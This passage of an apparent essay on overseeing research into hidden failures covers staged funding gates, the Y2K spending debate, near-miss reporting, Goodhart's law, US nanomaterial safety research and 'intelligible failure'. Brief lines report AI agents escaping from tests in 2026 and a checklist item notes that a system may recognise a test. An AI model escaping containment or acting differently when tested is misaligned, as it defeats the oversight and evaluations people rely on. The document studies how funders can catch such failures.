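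The judges should not depend on the project for their income or reputation. That rules out its leader and usually the grant officer who chose the project. The panel needs someone who can spot an experiment that is too easy to pass, and for an outdoor trial it should include people who live nearby. The funder should pay the panel the same amount whatever it decides, and publish the panel's reasons.

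Funding should stop by default, and each new payment should require a written decision that the project has met every condition. If the grant continues unless the panel objects, a project can pass a stage simply because a report was late or a meeting was cancelled. Some events, such as any contact between a test system and the outside world, should stop the money before any review takes place. The funder can let the panel approve exceptions, but the panel should record which condition the project missed and why it no longer matters, because each unexplained exception makes the next one easier to approve.

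Finally, the grant should separate the work that the gate controls from work that should continue if the project stops. SPICE's modellers, for example, could work without the balloon. If a gene drive trial ends early, someone still has to trap mosquitoes and check whether the modified genes are spreading. If an AI agent escapes, investigating it becomes more valuable. A funder could hold back a tenth of the grant for this work and pay it to a separate team, so that the people who know most about a failure do not lose their funding when it happens.

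## Judging whether the money was well spent

A funder who has released money in stages and stopped the projects that missed their conditions still has to find out whether the research did any good. If no disaster follows, the research may have removed the danger, the danger may never have existed, or the failure may not have happened yet.

Years without a disaster give little evidence about which of these explanations is right. Suppose all three start out equally likely, and a latent failure has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that a latent failure remains falls from 33 to 23 per cent. The other two explanations rise to about 38.5 per cent each, and they stay equally likely however many more years pass without one. A funder needs some other kind of evidence to tell whether the research mattered.

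### The year-2000 problem

In the 1960s and 1970s programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so a program could mistake 2000 for 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". By the late 1990s many people feared that power stations, banks and airports would fail together on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong.

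*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K fixes. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $200 billion to $500 billion. The American official in charge gave the lower figure on the day of the date change, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). The committee judged the spending necessary, but nobody seems to have done a full study of costs and benefits afterwards.

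Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's work on the year 2000 computer problem, thinks the danger was real and the repairs prevented a great deal of harm. He points to faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward. In 1998 a Swedish utility tried this on a nuclear reactor's computers, which could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried it at a car plant, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Some faults remained. Software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

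The Australian economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that the Y2K problem was overstated. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that for all but a few critical systems it would have been better to "fix on failure", that is, to wait for a fault to appear and then repair it. His best evidence is that countries, schools and small businesses that had prepared very little had hardly any trouble.

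That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Italy's spending was substantial. Critics often said that Italy had spent only £1.6 million, but *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) reports that this was just the running cost of its co-ordination office. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body created under the United Nations, which divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines as a rough allowance for how much technology it used. The United States spent $195 per line, Italy about half that at $97, and Venezuela $38.

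Countries that started late also benefited from the work of those that started early. Suppliers had already corrected widely used software, and better tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Some organisations simply set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others hid their faults. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

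Quiggin replies that if engineers had to check every device, other people's work could not have protected anyone who skipped the checks. He adds that if late starters could rely on early ones, Australia should have started late too. The first point is a good argument against checking every microwave oven. Starting late would have been sound advice for Australia alone, but somebody had to start early and build the tools.

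The two men are partly answering different questions. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed attention, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. Thomas's examples make a strong case that some repairs were essential, while the experience of small businesses suggests that many others could have waited. We cannot tell from either body of evidence what share of the $100 billion went on each kind of repair.

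A cheap experiment could have narrowed the disagreement. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into other equipment to fail. Tests in late 1999 found a rate of 0.001 per cent. If checking a device costs $50, a 2 per cent failure rate makes checking worthwhile when a failure would cost more than $2,500, while a 0.001 per cent rate raises that threshold to $5 million. By the rule of three, testing 3,000 randomly chosen devices and finding no failures would have put the rate below 0.1 per cent, for $150,000. Engineers would have needed a separate sample for each main type of device, since a lift and a missile launcher contain different chips. Companies could also have left a random tenth of their unimportant systems unrepaired and counted the failures.

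Few managers had any reason to try this. As Quiggin points out, anyone who recommended waiting risked being blamed for every failure, while anyone who recommended a full repair could call a quiet New Year a success. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that "no one much has changed their mind". To avoid the same stalemate, a funder has to say in advance what result would count against the programme.

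### Evidence that arrives before a disaster

A *near miss* is an event that could have done serious harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close together. The escapes of AI agents from tests in 2026 were also near misses. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a funder can learn from them sooner. But the number of reports depends on how willing people are to make them. If reports rise from 40 to 80 a year while the share of events reported rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the number of events has fallen from 200 to 160. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots since 1976, partly because people who fear punishment keep quiet.

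People can also read a near miss as proof of safety. Before the loss of *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded one of the Shuttle's rubber seals to a third of its radius. In tests, a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage meant the engineers did not understand them.

Failures found by outsiders are harder for a project to explain away, but their number depends on how long the outsiders look and what they are allowed to see. Two teams working separately give a better measure than one. Suppose one team finds 30 faults, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent, so its 20 faults are probably about 40 per cent of the total. That suggests about 50 faults, of which the teams have found 38. For engineered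 systems this estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the same easy faults.

A funder can also ask researchers to record predictions and score them later, as forecasting panels do. The scores help to judge between rival views only if those views imply different outcomes. Shortly before 2000, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted many errors with a "moderate" combined effect, according to E-Commerce Times. It was right, but Quiggin also expected little trouble, so a quiet New Year could not show whether the repairs had been necessary. The forecasts for unprepared countries were more useful. In September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Quiggin expected very few, and the outcome counts in his favour, even after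 allowing for the late repairs.

The most convincing evidence is often a finding that made somebody change a design or stop a release. A reviewer can trace what the researchers found, who acted on it and what they changed. BP's exploration business told its consultants that one error they found on its oil platforms had justified its entire year-2000 programme. Still, makers sometimes change a design because of a false alarm, and they might have found a real fault without the grant. Counting such changes also undervalues research that helps engineers avoid faults, because it leaves no fault to report.

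Independent replication protects against mistakes and wishful thinking by the original team, but it cannot show that the experiment resembled real use. Another laboratory could have repeated Boeing's fatigue test on a new, dry, properly bonded fuselage and got the same reassuring result. A funder should therefore pay some replicators to change the test conditions whose realism they most doubt.

### When grants depend on the measure

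Each of these measures becomes less reliable once people's income depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical patterns tended to break down when governments tried to use them for control, and the general problem is now called *Goodhart's law*.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 hours. It can find a minor fault in two hours or a subtle, dangerous one in 50. If the funder pays a fixed amount per fault, the laboratory earns 25 times as much by reporting 50 minor faults as by reporting two dangerous ones. The count can therefore become meaningless even if nobody cheats. Paying more for serious faults helps, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to describe every fault as serious.

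Something similar happened before 2000, when auditors wanted assurances that equipment was "compliant", meaning that it would handle the new dates correctly. Organisations that set their clocks back could claim to be compliant without fixing anything. Thomas also reports that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements.

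Researchers can prepare for a published target. A funder can reduce this problem by keeping some of its tests secret and replacing them when they become known. It can also pay outside experts to closely examine finished projects chosen at random, since researchers cannot easily prepare for every question an expert might ask. Most renewals can still depend on the quality of the work.

### Safety research on nanomaterials

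The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton launched in 2000, co-ordinates the nanotechnology research of more than a dozen federal agencies. By the 2010 budget request, its funding since 2001 had reached almost $12 billion. More than $350 million had gone to research on environmental, health and safety risks since 2005, an average of about $60 million a year. The share of the budget spent on this research rose from roughly 3 per cent in 2006 to about 5 or 6 per cent in the early 2010s.

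These shares depend on what the agencies counted. For 2006 they reported spending nearly $38 million on safety research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, reviewed the individual projects and found that only about $13 million had gone to work mainly concerned with risk. By that count, the share was about 1 per cent.

The National Research Council reviewed the government's safety strategy in 2009 and found that it did not amount to a strategy, because it had no clear goals, no plan for reaching them and no way to measure progress. The reviewers also criticised how the government had looked for gaps in its research. Officials had listed existing projects and matched them to questions about risk, but many were about other things, such as medical uses of nanomaterials, so the list made the gaps look smaller than they were.

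The government published a new safety strategy in 2011, and the safety budget grew. The Council proposed its own strategy in 2012. It found that researchers still knew little about some basics, such as what happens when people swallow nanomaterials, and wanted more work on the materials people were most likely to encounter. It was also concerned that the same initiative both promoted nanotechnology and studied its dangers, so it recommended separate management and budgets for each. In a 2013 follow-up, the Council found uneven progress. The initiative still had no central body that could direct the agencies' spending on safety.

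Some of the research changed advice to employers. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, one of the participating agencies, recommended that workers breathe air containing no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre. It relied largely on animal studies in which nanotubes had inflamed and scarred the lungs. The limit is not legally binding, and the recommendation does not show how many illnesses it has prevented. But a reviewer can trace the advice back to the experiments and check whether factories have reduced their workers' exposure.

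The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* reports that some critics still thought the government was not dealing with the risks in a timely or effective way. Comparing budgets over the years will not show whether they were right, partly because the categories have changed. According to the National Law Review's *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President’s FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), the initiative's latest budget report has a heading for "responsible development" that covers ethical and social questions as well as safety. The Council's reviews are more useful than the budget shares because the reviewers asked what the agencies needed to know and whether anyone was finding out.

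In the nanomaterials programme, the Council could recommend moving funds to a neglected question, but each agency controlled its own budget, a problem that money alone could not fix. A funder who commissions an outside review should first make sure that somebody has the power to act on it.

### Failed projects that teach something

A funder of research into hidden failures should expect many projects to fail, and a record with no failures may mean that it chose only easy projects. The American ARPA agencies, such as DARPA, face a similar problem because they fund ambitious technology. Russell (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, says that people connected with these agencies unofficially expect only 5 to 30 per cent of programmes to succeed.

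Adam Russell, an anthropologist who helped set up the health agency ARPA-H, distinguishes technical failures from mistakes. In a technical failure, a competent team tries a clearly stated idea and finds that it does not work. Russell calls this useful kind *intelligible failure*. When a project fails through carelessness or low standards, nobody learns whether the idea was any good.

Suppose a new method for detecting faults has a 30 per cent chance of being sound. A well-run trial succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the method is sound and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. If that trial fails, the chance that the method is sound drops to about 4 per cent, and the funder can move on. A poorly run trial might succeed only 20 per cent of the time with a sound method, and still 5 per cent of the time with an unsound one. If that trial fails, the chance drops only to about 27 per cent, so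 the funder has paid for a trial and learnt almost nothing.

Russell recommends asking programme managers to predict how likely each project is to succeed, recording what went right and wrong, and tracking failure rates. If managers give 40 projects a 30 per cent chance each, about 12 should succeed, though chance could easily make it anywhere from six to 18. If 30 succeed, the managers are either much too pessimistic or calling safe projects risky.

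One contributor to *Embracing Intelligible Failure*, a collection of replies to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests asking reviewers to estimate separately the chances that the team will do the work badly, that the idea is technically impossible, and that nobody will want the result. These estimates would make a failure easier to interpret. If reviewers expected a technical problem but the project failed because the team did the work badly, the funder has learnt about its choice of teams but still does not know whether the idea works.

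Russell presents his advice as predictions and expects some of them to be wrong. Nobody has much data on what makes these agencies succeed. Two other contributors warn that agencies should try to prevent accidents and misuse rather than learn from them afterwards. Their example is Agent Orange, a herbicide that DARPA introduced in the Vietnam War despite warnings about its effects on health. A failed experiment in a contained laboratory may be well worth its cost, but funders should not excuse harm to people outside the laboratory by calling it a useful failure.

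### A checklist for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer should choose grants to review at random and, where possible, read the early documents before learning how each project ended. Otherwise a lucky result can make a careless decision look wise. The reviewer should explain each answer in writing and not combine the answers into a score, because grant officers would soon learn to raise the score without making better decisions.

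1. **Did the funder name the reason why the failure might stay hidden?** "More safety testing" is not a reason. The file should say, for example, that the failure is too rare to appear in a trial or that the system may recognise a test, and the research should address that reason.
2. **Did anyone calculate the limit of testing?** There should be a figure for how many clean trials the project could run and what failure rate they would rule out. The reviewer should check whether later claims of safety went beyond it.
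3. **Did the funder record ranges and dissent?** The reviewer can ask the dissenters whether the file describes their views fairly.
4. **Did the funder keep to its stopping conditions?** The reviewer should compare the original conditions with what happened at each stage, and read the reasons for every exception. If no project ever stopped, the conditions may have been too easy to meet.
5. **Did later evidence move the money?** The reviewer should pick the most important findings of the past few years and compare the budget before and after each one. If a test turned out to miss most planted faults and its funding stayed the same, the funder should be able to explain why.
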